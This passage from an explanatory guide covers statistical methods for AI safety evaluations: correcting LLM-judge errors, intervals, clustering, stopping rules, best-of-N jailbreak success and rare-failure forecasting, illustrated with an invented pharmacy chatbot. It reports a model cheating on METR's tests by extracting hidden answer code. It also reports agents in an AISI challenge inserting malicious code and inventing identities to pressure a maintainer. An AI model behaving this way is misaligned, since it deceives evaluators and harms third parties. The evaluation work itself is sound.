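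*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for dividing human labels between failures and safe outputs that makes the corrected estimate as precise as possible. For the pharmacy, the rule works out to roughly 20 safe conversations for every known failure, whereas the auditor used four per failure. Almost all conversations are safe, so a small error in the false-positive rate affects the result much more than an error in the sensitivity.

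### Combining a few human labels with many machine labels

Lee and colleagues tested the Rogan–Gladen correction in 10,000 simulated evaluations at each of 21 true accuracy levels, using a judge that correctly recognised 90 per cent of right answers and 70 per cent of wrong ones. They calculated a 95 per cent interval for each result, a range that should contain the true accuracy in 95 of 100 repetitions. Intervals based on the judge's raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few accuracy levels, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95 per cent of the time.

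They then used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous models' answers. With human labels for a tenth of the comparisons, the correction reduced the average bias for all six models tested. The intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which was often too wide to separate models of similar quality.

Prediction-powered inference, a newer family of methods, corrects the judge's result without needing its sensitivity or false-positive rate. The auditor draws a small random sample for people to label, measures how much the judge overcounts or undercounts failures in it, and adjusts the judge's result on the large sample by that amount. Suppose a judge flags 7 per cent of 10,000 answers from a bank's chatbot. In a separate random sample of 500 answers, it flags 6 per cent and people find failures in 4 per cent. The judge overcounts by 2 percentage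 points, so the estimated failure rate is 5 per cent.

With a random sample of human-labelled outputs, the estimate from prediction-powered inference (PPI) is right on average even if the judge is biased. A tuned version, PPI++, gives the judge's labels less weight when they are less informative. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that, with the right weight, the estimate is guaranteed to be at least as precise as one from the human labels alone. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared PPI with the Rogan–Gladen correction and found PPI more precise, both in theory and across a wide range of simulations.

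Prediction-powered inference would give a badly wrong answer with the pharmacists' 500 labels, though, because the auditor deliberately included many failures. The judge flagged 92 of the 500 conversations and the pharmacists flagged 100, so the judge seems to undercount by 8 in 500, or 1.6 percentage points. Adding that to 1.2 per cent gives 2.8 per cent, more than three times the Rogan–Gladen result. In the logs, where failures are rare, the judge probably overcounts. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference is generally biased when the failure rate differs between the labelled sample and the test data. The Rogan–Gladen correction avoids this bias as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same.

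Drawing the labelled conversations at random would remove the bias, but if the true rate is 0.78 per cent, a sample of 500 would contain only about four failures. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the usual formula for the interval becomes less reliable with small labelled samples, and offers methods that repeatedly resample the data as an alternative.

Sometimes the auditor would do better to use only human labels. Lee and colleagues tried seven model judges on Chatbot Arena, and none gave a corrected result that varied less than an estimate from the same number of human labels alone. On an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval, one of the cheaper judges did beat human labels alone. Predicting which answer people will prefer is still hard for newer models. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on only 68 per cent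 of about 55,000 comparisons. The paper proposes using the model's labels only where another program predicts that they will match people's.

### When the correction makes things worse

Reusing a judge's error rates from one model to evaluate another can produce badly wrong estimates. Auditors may do this because each new measurement requires people to label more examples. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) demonstrates the problem by comparing two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. The table shows the estimates when another model, Mistral Large, was the judge.

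| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3 (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate human labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

With shared error rates, the correction made a wrong result much worse and still gave an interval that excluded zero. PPI++ identified the better model but exaggerated its lead. The judge was too inaccurate for this comparison. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by Youden's J, the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. J equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Mistral Large scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. The Rogan–Gladen correction divides by J, so a J of 0.09 multiplies any error in the numerator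 by about 11.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with an interval, and making a weaker claim when J is low or differs between models. But acceptable values of J don't guarantee a good comparison. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the difference in J could have been due to chance, yet applying the same correction to both still made Gemma 3 look clearly less accurate.

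The pharmacy judge's J of 0.895 is high, but the auditor measured it on release 3.2 of the assistant. Release 3.3 might write longer answers or add more warnings, which the judge might handle less well. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes judges that become less reliable when the model, the type of attack or the kind of harm changes. Using several judges doesn't necessarily help. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), extra judges can add variation if they interpret the criteria differently, and model judges may suit obvious dangers better than those that depend on context. Whether a dose is dangerous depends heavily on the customer, so pharmacists should label a fresh sample for every release.

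All these corrections also treat the human labels as correct. If pharmacists disagree about what counts as dangerous, a correction can only bring the judge's result closer to the opinions of those who supplied the labels.

### When the scoring rule decides the result

Even when a judge applies a rule perfectly, the result can be in doubt because people disagree about the rule. METR (2026) had this problem when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

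| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

How METR counts cheating changes GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated time horizon by a factor of more than 20. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that, depending on the rule, the model ranks below or far above Claude Mythos Preview, which had a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

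Each rule has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a customer who wants working software, but a model that cheated might have been able to complete the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied partly on other test scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was probably not far beyond the best existing ones.

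The pharmacy auditor should therefore decide what counts as a failure before anyone scores the conversations, for the same reason that the chain should set its tolerable rate before the test. The auditor should also keep each transcript and the reason for its score. Then, if the chain's managers think a wrong dose shouldn't count once the assistant has corrected it, someone can recount the failures under their rule without rerunning the audit.

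## Putting uncertainty on a measured failure rate

The judge flagged 24 of the 2,000 pharmacy conversations. In another random sample from the same month, it might flag 17 or 31, even though the assistant had not changed. Auditors express this uncertainty as an interval, a range of true rates that fit the count reasonably well.

A 95 per cent confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true rate in 95 per cent of repeated samples. The 95 per cent describes the method, not the particular interval the auditor calculated. A 95 per cent credible interval is more direct, because it has a 95 per cent probability of containing the true rate. To calculate one, the auditor must start from a prior, a distribution that expresses what they believed about the rate before seeing the data. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) note in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that people commonly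 misread confidence intervals as credible intervals.

The simplest prior treats every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. After f failures in n conversations, the auditor's belief about the rate follows a beta distribution with parameters 1 + f and 1 + n − f, and the credible interval runs from its 2.5th to 97.5th percentile.

A stronger prior can distort the estimate. Suppose the judge had flagged 2 of 10,000 conversations with the previous release, and the auditor used that result as the prior for release 3.2. The estimated flag rate for 3.2 would fall from 1.2 per cent to about 0.2 per cent, because the old conversations outnumber the new ones five to one. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) suggest reusing an older version's results like this to rank models with fewer tests. This is risky in an audit, because the new release may have changed the behaviour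 that the auditor is measuring.

### The interval for 24 flags

The usual confidence interval is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the pharmacy, this gives 0.72 to 1.68 per cent. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of large samples approximately follow a bell curve.

Edwin Wilson published a better interval for proportions in 1927:

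(p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate, n is the sample size and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. With p = 0.012 and n = 2,000, the interval is 0.81 to 1.78 per cent. The credible interval from the simplest prior is the same to two decimal places.

Bowyer and colleagues compared the methods on simulated tests whose true success rates they knew. With 100 questions, the usual 95 per cent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 per cent of the time, and less often on smaller tests. Resampling the data (bootstrapping) didn't fix this. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage even on small tests, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend them whenever a test has fewer than a few hundred questions.

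When failures are rare, a few hundred conversations are far too few for the usual formula to be safe. The simulations used success rates spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, so few of them tested rare failures. If an assistant fails in 1 conversation in 1,000, a sample of 2,000 contains no failures about 14 per cent of the time, and the usual formula then gives an interval containing only zero. An auditor can avoid this by always using Wilson's formula, which takes no extra work.

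### Carrying the judge's errors through

The interval of 0.8 to 1.8 per cent is for the rate of flags. Correcting for the judge's mistakes reduced the 1.2 per cent to 0.78 per cent, but the auditor also estimated the judge's error rates from samples, so those rates need intervals too. The judge caught 90 of 100 known failures, for which Wilson's formula gives an interval of 83 to 94 per cent for its sensitivity. It wrongly flagged 2 of 400 safe conversations, which gives an interval of 0.14 to 1.8 per cent for its false-positive rate.

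The corrected rate is highest when the flag rate is at the top of its interval and both of the judge's rates are at the bottom of theirs:

(0.0178 − 0.0014) / (0.826 − 0.0014) ≈ 0.020, or 2%

At the other extreme, the false-positive rate is higher than the flag rate and the formula gives a negative number, which the auditor treats as zero. So the corrected rate ranges from zero to about 2 per cent. This range is wider than a 95 per cent interval because it assumes that all three estimates are at their worst at once. Each has about a 1 in 40 chance of being that far off in the wrong direction, so the chance of all three being that far off is about 1 in 64,000.

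The auditor can get a proper interval by simulation. Software draws a flag rate, a sensitivity and a false-positive rate at random, each from its own beta distribution, puts them into the correction formula and records the result. After 100,000 rounds, the auditor discards the lowest and highest 2.5 per cent of the results. For the pharmacy, the remaining range is roughly zero to 1.5 per cent. About 15 per cent of the rounds give a negative rate, so the auditor still can't rule out that every flag was a false alarm.

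Most of this uncertainty comes from the judge's false-positive rate, so sampling 20,000 conversations instead of 2,000 would narrow the range only slightly.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents software for calculating corrected intervals. It says that calculating statistics directly from a judge's raw scores is the status quo, and that the risk of doing so is far too great. In the pharmacy case, someone relying on the raw interval would think the assistant fails at least 80 times as often as the chain allows, even though the corrected interval includes zero.

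### When a test finds no failures

Suppose instead that pharmacists had read all 2,000 conversations and found nothing dangerous. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean conversations in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

With 2,000 clean conversations, the bound is 0.15 per cent, or 1 in 667, which is 15 times the chain's limit of 1 in 10,000. The auditor needs about 30,000 clean conversations to support that limit, and about three million, or three months of the chain's entire traffic, to support a claim of one in a million. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the auditor would then need 47,000 conversations to support the chain's limit.

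Assistants with failure rates well below the limit often fail such a test. If an assistant's true rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, 30,000 conversations contain 1.5 failures on average, and the chance that they contain none is only 22 per cent. The 3/n bound doesn't hold if the chain starts again after each failure and reports only the clean run. An assistant whose rate is exactly at the limit has a 5 per cent chance of passing one test, but about a 40 per cent chance of passing at least one of ten.

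The bound also assumes that every failure is caught. If a judge catches only 90 per cent of them, the bound rises to 3/(0.9n), or about 3.3/n. Pharmacists would have to read the judge's false alarms, about 15,000 in three million conversations, before anyone could report finding no failures.

### Related questions and repeated answers

All these formulas treat each conversation as independent evidence. That is reasonable for a random sample from the logs, but often not for a written test. If a pharmacist writes ten versions of a question about methotrexate, an assistant may pass or fail all ten because they test the same facts about the drug. In that case, the ten answers together provide little more evidence than one answer would.

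Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences, for questions that come in related groups:

clustered standard error = √(SE² + S/n²)

SE is the usual standard error. To get S, the auditor multiplies the two scores' differences from the overall average for each pair of different questions in the same group, then adds up the products, counting every pair in both orders. If the model tends to succeed or fail on related questions together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows; otherwise, the products roughly cancel out.

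On DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from the usual formula, which treats the questions as independent. The clustered error is 3.05 times as large, so the questions gave about as much precision as 9,622/3.05², or roughly 1,030, independent ones. On another reading benchmark, RACE-H, the increase was only 10 per cent. An auditor has to calculate the increase from the scores because it can't be inferred from the number of groups.

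Asking the same question again has limited value for a related reason. A score varies partly because some questions are harder than others and partly because the model's answer to the same question varies. Repeats reduce only the variation in answers. With n questions and K answers to each:

variance of the average score = (variance between questions + variance within questions / K) / n

Miller considers a benchmark whose questions range evenly from ones the model always gets wrong to ones it always gets right. Sampling two answers per question cuts the variance by a third and sampling four cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Asking three times as many questions once each would also cut it by two thirds. Miller also reports a threefold increase in the standard error, which comes from asking different questions about the same passage. *evalci* (2026),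 which presents a software library for these calculations, mistakenly attributes that increase to repeated sampling.

When failures are rare, repeating questions adds nothing if the assistant always fails on the same few, but it works as well as adding new questions if the assistant is equally likely to fail on every question. The auditor doesn't know in advance which case is closer to the truth, so adding new questions is safer. Lowering the temperature to make the answers consistent doesn't help, because it changes the behaviour under test. In one of Miller's examples, it also triples the part of the variance that repeats can't remove.

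Reusing questions helps when the auditor compares two releases. The auditor gives both releases the same questions, subtracts one score from the other on each question and calculates the standard error of the mean difference. If the two releases' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the estimated difference is half what it would be with separate questions.

Clustered standard errors still depend on the central limit theorem, so they need many groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals based on these errors had the wrong coverage on small tests, even though the formula accounted for the grouping. An auditor with 200 questions about 12 drugs has only 12 groups and needs another method.

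Sometimes nobody has recorded which prompts are related. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, group prompts by the similarity of their embeddings and estimate the number of groups from the data. On four sets of attack prompts, they found that treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. They tested only two small models. Their method gives each group equal weight, however many prompts it contains. That suits a collection of attacks with fifty variations of one trick, but it would be wrong for a random sample of pharmacy conversations, where topics that customers ask about more often should count for more.

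### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical Bayesian model jointly estimates each group's failure rate and how much the groups differ. Suppose the pharmacy auditor sorts conversations by drug and finds one failure in five conversations about a rarely used drug. Five conversations are too few to make the raw rate of 20 per cent reliable, but using the overall average instead would ignore the evidence they provide about that drug.

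The model compromises between them. As an illustration, say the drugs average 1.2 per cent and differ so little that this average deserves as much weight as 100 conversations. The estimate for the rare drug is then:

(1.2 + 1) / (100 + 5) ≈ 2.1%

For a drug with 200 failures in 1,000 conversations, the same calculation gives (1.2 + 200) / (100 + 1,000), or about 18 per cent, close to the raw rate of 20 per cent. Statisticians call this partial pooling. This example uses a fixed weight of 100, but a hierarchical model estimates the weight from the data and includes the uncertainty about it in the final interval.

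HiBayES (Luettgau et al., 2025) applies hierarchical Bayesian models to AI tests, in which answers are grouped by question, questions by task, and tasks by broader subject. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) reports that HiBayES gives better calibrated uncertainty estimates than conventional methods, especially when there is little data.

Hierarchical models can also understate uncertainty. In a simulation by Pilditch, of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), 94 per cent intervals contained the true value only about 80 per cent of the time. Pooling is especially risky when one group really is different from the rest. If the assistant gets methotrexate wrong every time but the sample contains only two conversations about it, the model will pull the estimate towards the average for safer drugs. A pharmacist who knows that methotrexate is unusual should test it separately.

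### Stopping a test early

Most tests repeat every question a fixed number of times, even after the result is clear. An adaptive test uses the results so far to choose the next question or decide when to stop.

Pilditch's software, optstop, keeps testing until the credible interval is narrower than a chosen width. In nine trial settings, each with about 2,000 planned answers, it would have cut the number of answers needed by 57 to 97 per cent. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shortened tests gave scores within 0.006 of the full tests' scores on average. The reduction was largest for continuous scores, because a graded answer carries more information than a pass or fail.

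These savings don't carry over to rare failures. The trial settings aimed for an interval 5 percentage points wide, which is 500 times the pharmacy chain's limit. As a safeguard, when the measured rate is below 1 per cent, the software by default multiplies the interval's width by five before checking whether to stop. Even so, a simple beta model would reach the target after about 350 conversations with no failures, when the true rate could still be about 1 in 100. The auditor could set a much narrower target, but would then again need tens of thousands of conversations without a failure.

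*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many questions in a benchmark a model passes with at least a given probability. The method asks questions repeatedly, and after each answer it picks the question whose next answer should reduce the uncertainty most. It therefore spends few repeats on questions that the model clearly passes or fails. It needed 43 to 44 per cent fewer answers on two benchmarks for AI agents and over 50 per cent fewer on a benchmark of chatbot conversations.

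On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, the method had little advantage over repeating every request equally often, because the model refused nearly all of them and left few uncertain ones to concentrate on. The advantage will often be small in safety audits of well-behaved systems for the same reason. The method also measures uncertainty only about the questions in the benchmark, so an auditor who wants a failure rate for real customers still needs more questions.

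Hariri and colleagues also add trials until a credible interval is narrow enough. They ranked 11 models on mathematics problems and measured how many trials per problem it took to settle on the ranking they got after 80. On one competition's problems, their method needed about 44 trials on average, while pass@k, the chance of at least one correct answer in k tries, needed about 70. With their simplest prior, their method ranks models identically to plain average accuracy, so it needs fewer trials because it doesn't use pass@k. The credible intervals can also show when a lead is too small to trust.

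An auditor who plans to check the results along the way should write down the stopping rule first, because ordinary confidence intervals assume a sample size fixed in advance. A Bayesian credible interval is the same whether or not the auditor planned to stop at that point, provided the auditor reports all the results.

### Two results from the UK's AI Security Institute

In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, with internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it.

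Failures in 10 of 122 runs give a rate of 8.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent Wilson interval of 4.5 to 14.4 per cent if the runs are independent. AISI catalogued 19 actions in those 10 runs, but using 19 as the numerator would be a mistake because, as AISI explains, the actions weren't separate incidents and came mainly from one agent's sustained activity.

The runs weren't fully independent either. One agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them, so misconduct in one run made it more likely in others. One such cluster isn't enough to calculate a reliable correction. For example, if the 122 runs gave only as much information as 40 independent ones, the interval would widen to about 3 to 21 per cent.

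The overall rate also depends on how often AISI ran each model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, while the other five models didn't misbehave in any of their 44 runs. For Mythos 5 alone, the interval is 11 to 35 per cent, again assuming the runs are independent. These intervals don't apply to ordinary use. Some runs had a faulty task description that made the challenge seem impossible without going out of bounds, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other contexts.

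Ten attempts are too few to compare two models in AISI's tests of cyber capability. One test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that by May a newer checkpoint had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

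The newer checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and the older one and GPT-5.5 each succeeded in 3 of 10, but these counts don't establish a difference in success rates. Under Fisher's exact test, if the nine successes in either comparison were divided at random between two groups of ten attempts, the split would be at least as uneven as 3 and 6 about 37 per cent of the time (p ≈ 0.37). Against 3 in 10, the newer checkpoint would have needed 9 successes to bring p below the customary 0.05.

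These results don't establish that the models are equal, either. If the true success rates were 30 and 60 per cent, AISI would need between 40 and 50 attempts per model for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap. There is other evidence that the newer checkpoint is stronger. It completed a second simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and the older one had never completed it. AISI could learn more from the same ten attempts by comparing how many of the 32 steps each model finished, since the all-or-nothing score counts a run that stops at step 30 as a failure, the same as one that stops at step 2.

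## Estimating failures at the scale of real use

The corrected failure rate of the invented pharmacy assistant is 0.78 per cent. If the 2,000 sampled conversations are typical of the month's million, the number that contain dangerous dosage advice is about:

1,000,000 × 0.0078 = 7,800 a month

The simulated range of zero to 1.5 per cent corresponds to zero to 15,000 conversations. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from not knowing the true failure rate, and chance variation adds very little. If failures occur independently and the true average is 7,800 a month, the count in any one month will usually be within about 180 of that.

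### How the mix of questions changes the total

The multiplication assumes that customers keep asking the same mix of questions. Software engineers call the distribution of inputs a system receives in real use its operational profile. A random sample from one month's logs reflects that month's profile, which may not match the next month's.

Suppose 8 per cent of the pharmacy's conversations are about an adult's dose and 2 per cent are about a child's. The assistant gives dangerous advice in 6 per cent of the conversations about adults, in 15 per cent of those about children and in none of the others. The overall rate is:

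0.08 × 6% + 0.02 × 15% = 0.78%

In flu season, parents ask about fever medicine and the share of conversations about children's doses rises to 6 per cent. The overall rate becomes 0.08 × 6% + 0.06 × 15%, or 1.38 per cent. That is 13,800 dangerous conversations a month instead of 7,800, although the assistant is unchanged.

The flu-season forecast depends heavily on the roughly 40 of the 2,000 sampled conversations that would be about a child's dose. Six failures in 40 give a 95 per cent interval of 7 to 29 per cent for the failure rate, so the flu-season total could be anywhere from about 9,000 to 22,000 even if the auditor knew everything else exactly. An auditor who expects a topic to grow should sample more of it in advance.

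Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, build this weighting into a method called HIP-LLM. They sort tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and divide each domain into subdomains. A hierarchical Bayesian model estimates the success rate in each subdomain, with partial pooling within a domain but not between domains. The overall success rate is the sum, over all subdomains, of:

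domain's share of use × subdomain's share of the domain × subdomain's success rate

In the paper's data, GPT-4o answered 90.9 per cent of yes-or-no reading questions correctly but only 55.2 per cent of questions from school reading exams. If exam questions make up a tenth of its reading tasks, its weighted accuracy is 87 per cent. If they make up nine tenths, it is 59 per cent. The same change lowers Claude Sonnet 4.5's weighted accuracy only from 89 to 85 per cent, because it did almost equally well on both tests. However, the paper elsewhere ranks GPT-4o second of four models on the exam questions, although 55.2 per cent is by far the lowest of the four scores. The example still shows how weighting works, but the score itself may be a mistake.

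HIP-LLM gives a range of estimates because it starts from a set of priors instead of a single one. If a coin lands heads in 3 of 10 tosses, a beta prior with both parameters equal to 2 gives an estimated chance of heads of 5/14, or 0.36. If each parameter can be anywhere from 1 to 3, the estimate ranges from 4/14 to 6/14, or 0.29 to 0.43. (The paper prints 0.31 to 0.38, which doesn't match the priors it uses.) With thousands of tosses, the range would be very narrow because the choice of prior would hardly affect the estimate.

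That range reflects uncertainty about the priors, not about what users will ask. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues allow the shares of use to be uncertain too, but they treat them as fixed in their theorems and set them in proportion to benchmark size in most of their experiments. The pharmacy auditor should therefore calculate the total under several plausible profiles of use. If children's doses could make up 2 to 6 per cent of conversations, the total ranges from 7,800 to 13,800, before accounting for uncertainty about the failure rates.

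The paper's simulation doesn't settle how much a better profile improves the estimate, so the case for weighting by use rests on the arithmetic. With large samples, HIP-LLM had a bigger error when it used the true profile than when it used the sizes of the datasets. For two of the three profiles, its median estimates also lie outside its 90 per cent intervals, which can't happen if the calculations are right.

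Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define reliability as the chance of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure. If conversations are independent and the failure rate is 0.78 per cent, the pharmacy has a 46 per cent chance of completing 100 of them without giving dangerous advice. If the rate is uncertain, an auditor who uses only its average will underestimate this chance. For example, if the rate is equally likely to be zero or 1.56 per cent, the average is still 0.78 per cent, but the chance of 100 conversations without dangerous advice is (1 + 0.9844¹⁰⁰)/2, or about 60 per cent.

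### Success over repeated tries

Most customers ask a question once, but someone who wants advice on misusing a medicine can keep trying. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all N tries fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. So:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

This is why 392 tries at one request weren't comparable with a single try in the Llama 2 example. But p has to be the success rate for that particular request. Suppose half of a red team's requests succeed 20 per cent of the time and the other half never do. If p is set to the average, 10 per cent, the formula predicts almost certain success within 100 tries, but half the requests would still fail.

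Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, deal with this by assuming that success rates vary between requests according to a beta distribution with parameters α and β. The average success rate for one try is α/(α + β). To find the chance that N tries at the same request all fail, they average (1 − θ)ᴺ over the distribution, where θ is the success rate of one request. The result, which the paper writes with gamma functions, is a product of N fractions:

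β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1)

Each fraction is the chance that the next try fails when all the earlier ones have failed. In one simulation, Feng and colleagues set α to 0.4 and β to 4. The first try fails with probability 4/4.4, so it succeeds about 9 per cent of the time. After 100 failures, the next try succeeds with probability 0.4/104.4, or about 0.4 per cent, because the requests that have not succeeded by then are mostly very hard.

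An attacker who will accept any harmful answer can switch to a new request after each failure. Each try then has the average 9 per cent chance of success, so the attacker succeeds much sooner.

| Tries | Chance of success, same request every time | Chance of success, new random request every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 89% | Almost 100% |

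When N is large, the chance that every try at one request fails is roughly proportional to N^(−α). With α at 0.4, ten times as many tries cut it by a factor of 10^0.4, or about 2.5. A red team that has tried each request n times can therefore predict the success rate for a larger number N:

1 − (1 − success rate in n tries) × (n/N)^α

The team estimates α by finding the beta distribution that makes the observed number of successes for each request most probable. In the simulated case, a success rate of 74 per cent in 100 tries gives 1 − 0.26 × 0.1^0.4, or about 90 per cent, in 1,000 tries, close to the exact figure of 89 per cent.

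Feng and colleagues tested this formula on 159 harmful requests, using three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two judges. For each of the 12 combinations, they made 10,000 tries per request to establish the true success rate over 1,000 tries, then predicted that rate from only 100 tries. The predictions were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points according to the abstract, but 1.25 according to the introduction. The abstract is probably right, because the 12 errors in the paper's results average 1.66. A simpler method, which put each request's observed success rate into the formula for repeated tries, was off by 12.04 points because it treated every request that failed all 100 times as impossible.

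Nine of the 12 predictions were below the true rate and two were above it. Underestimates are the more dangerous error. In the worst case, Feng and colleagues predicted 82.5 per cent and the true rate was 88.6. The beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the 12 combinations, but the predictions were still fairly accurate in the other three.

The beta distribution also implies that every request eventually succeeds, which is wrong if a filter blocks some requests every time. If a fifth of requests can never succeed and the rest follow the simulated distribution, the success rate over 1,000 tries is 0.8 × 89, or about 71 per cent, and it can never exceed 80 per cent. Feng and colleagues provide an extension for this case. The extension is hard to use with small tests, because a request that succeeds once in 1,000 tries on average will fail 100 times in a row about 90 per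 cent of the time.

The number of tries can also change which attack looks more dangerous. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a model trained to write adversarial additions to requests succeeded more often in one try than randomly scrambling the letters did (about 27 versus 15 per cent, as implied by the fitted distributions). By 15 tries, scrambling had overtaken it, and after 1,000 tries scrambling had succeeded on 92.6 per cent of requests, compared with 75.2 per cent for the trained model. A company that ranked the two attacks by their first try would focus on blocking the wrong one if its attackers were persistent.

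An auditor with a fixed number of tries should spread them over many requests. With 10,000 tries on the simulated distribution, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely by making about ten tries at each of 1,000 requests. They also rearranged the formula to predict how many tries an attack needs to succeed on 95 per cent of requests. Their three published predictions were 466, 382 and 197 tries, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

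False alarms also accumulate over repeated tries. The pharmacy's judge wrongly flags about 0.5 per cent of safe conversations. If the assistant refuses a request all 1,000 times it is tried, and the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. Feng and colleagues include the judge's verdict in the process they model, so their formula could accurately predict a success rate made up entirely of false alarms. To rule this out, someone has to read the answers that the judge counts as successes.

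### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

A test with no failures gives only an upper bound on the failure rate, and that bound is often too high to be reassuring at the scale of real use. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent once the public uses a model. Suppose one request in a hundred million makes a chatbot likely to give a harmful answer. A test of a million requests will probably include no such requests, but ten billion requests from users will include about a hundred.

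In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from tests in which they don't occur. They measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that it produces a harmful answer, instead of recording whether it did. Two queries could both get safe answers even if one had an elicitation probability of one in a billion and the other one in a thousand, which would make the second a million times more likely to produce a harmful answer.

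From the model's own probabilities for each next piece of text, the researchers could calculate the probability of one specific harmful sentence without waiting for it to appear. They converted each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Then they looked at the share S of queries that score above each level. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives reasons to expect that for many distributions ln S falls along a straight line at the highest scores:

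ln S = a × score + b

Here a is negative, because fewer queries reach a higher score. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. If Q is the score that one query in n exceeds, S equals 1/n at that score. So:

−ln n = aQ + b

Q = −(ln n + b)/a

The paper prints ln n − b in the last step, which appears to be a slip. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, use the plus sign. Converting the score back into a probability gives:

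−ln p = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a)

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies −ln p by the same factor, where p is the highest elicitation probability among them. Suppose p is 0.0001 among 100 queries and 0.001 among 1,000. Then −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91, and we can forecast that it will fall by another quarter with each further tenfold increase. Two points are enough to determine the line in this example, but a real forecast would use ten.

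| Number of queries | −ln p | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.006 (forecast) |
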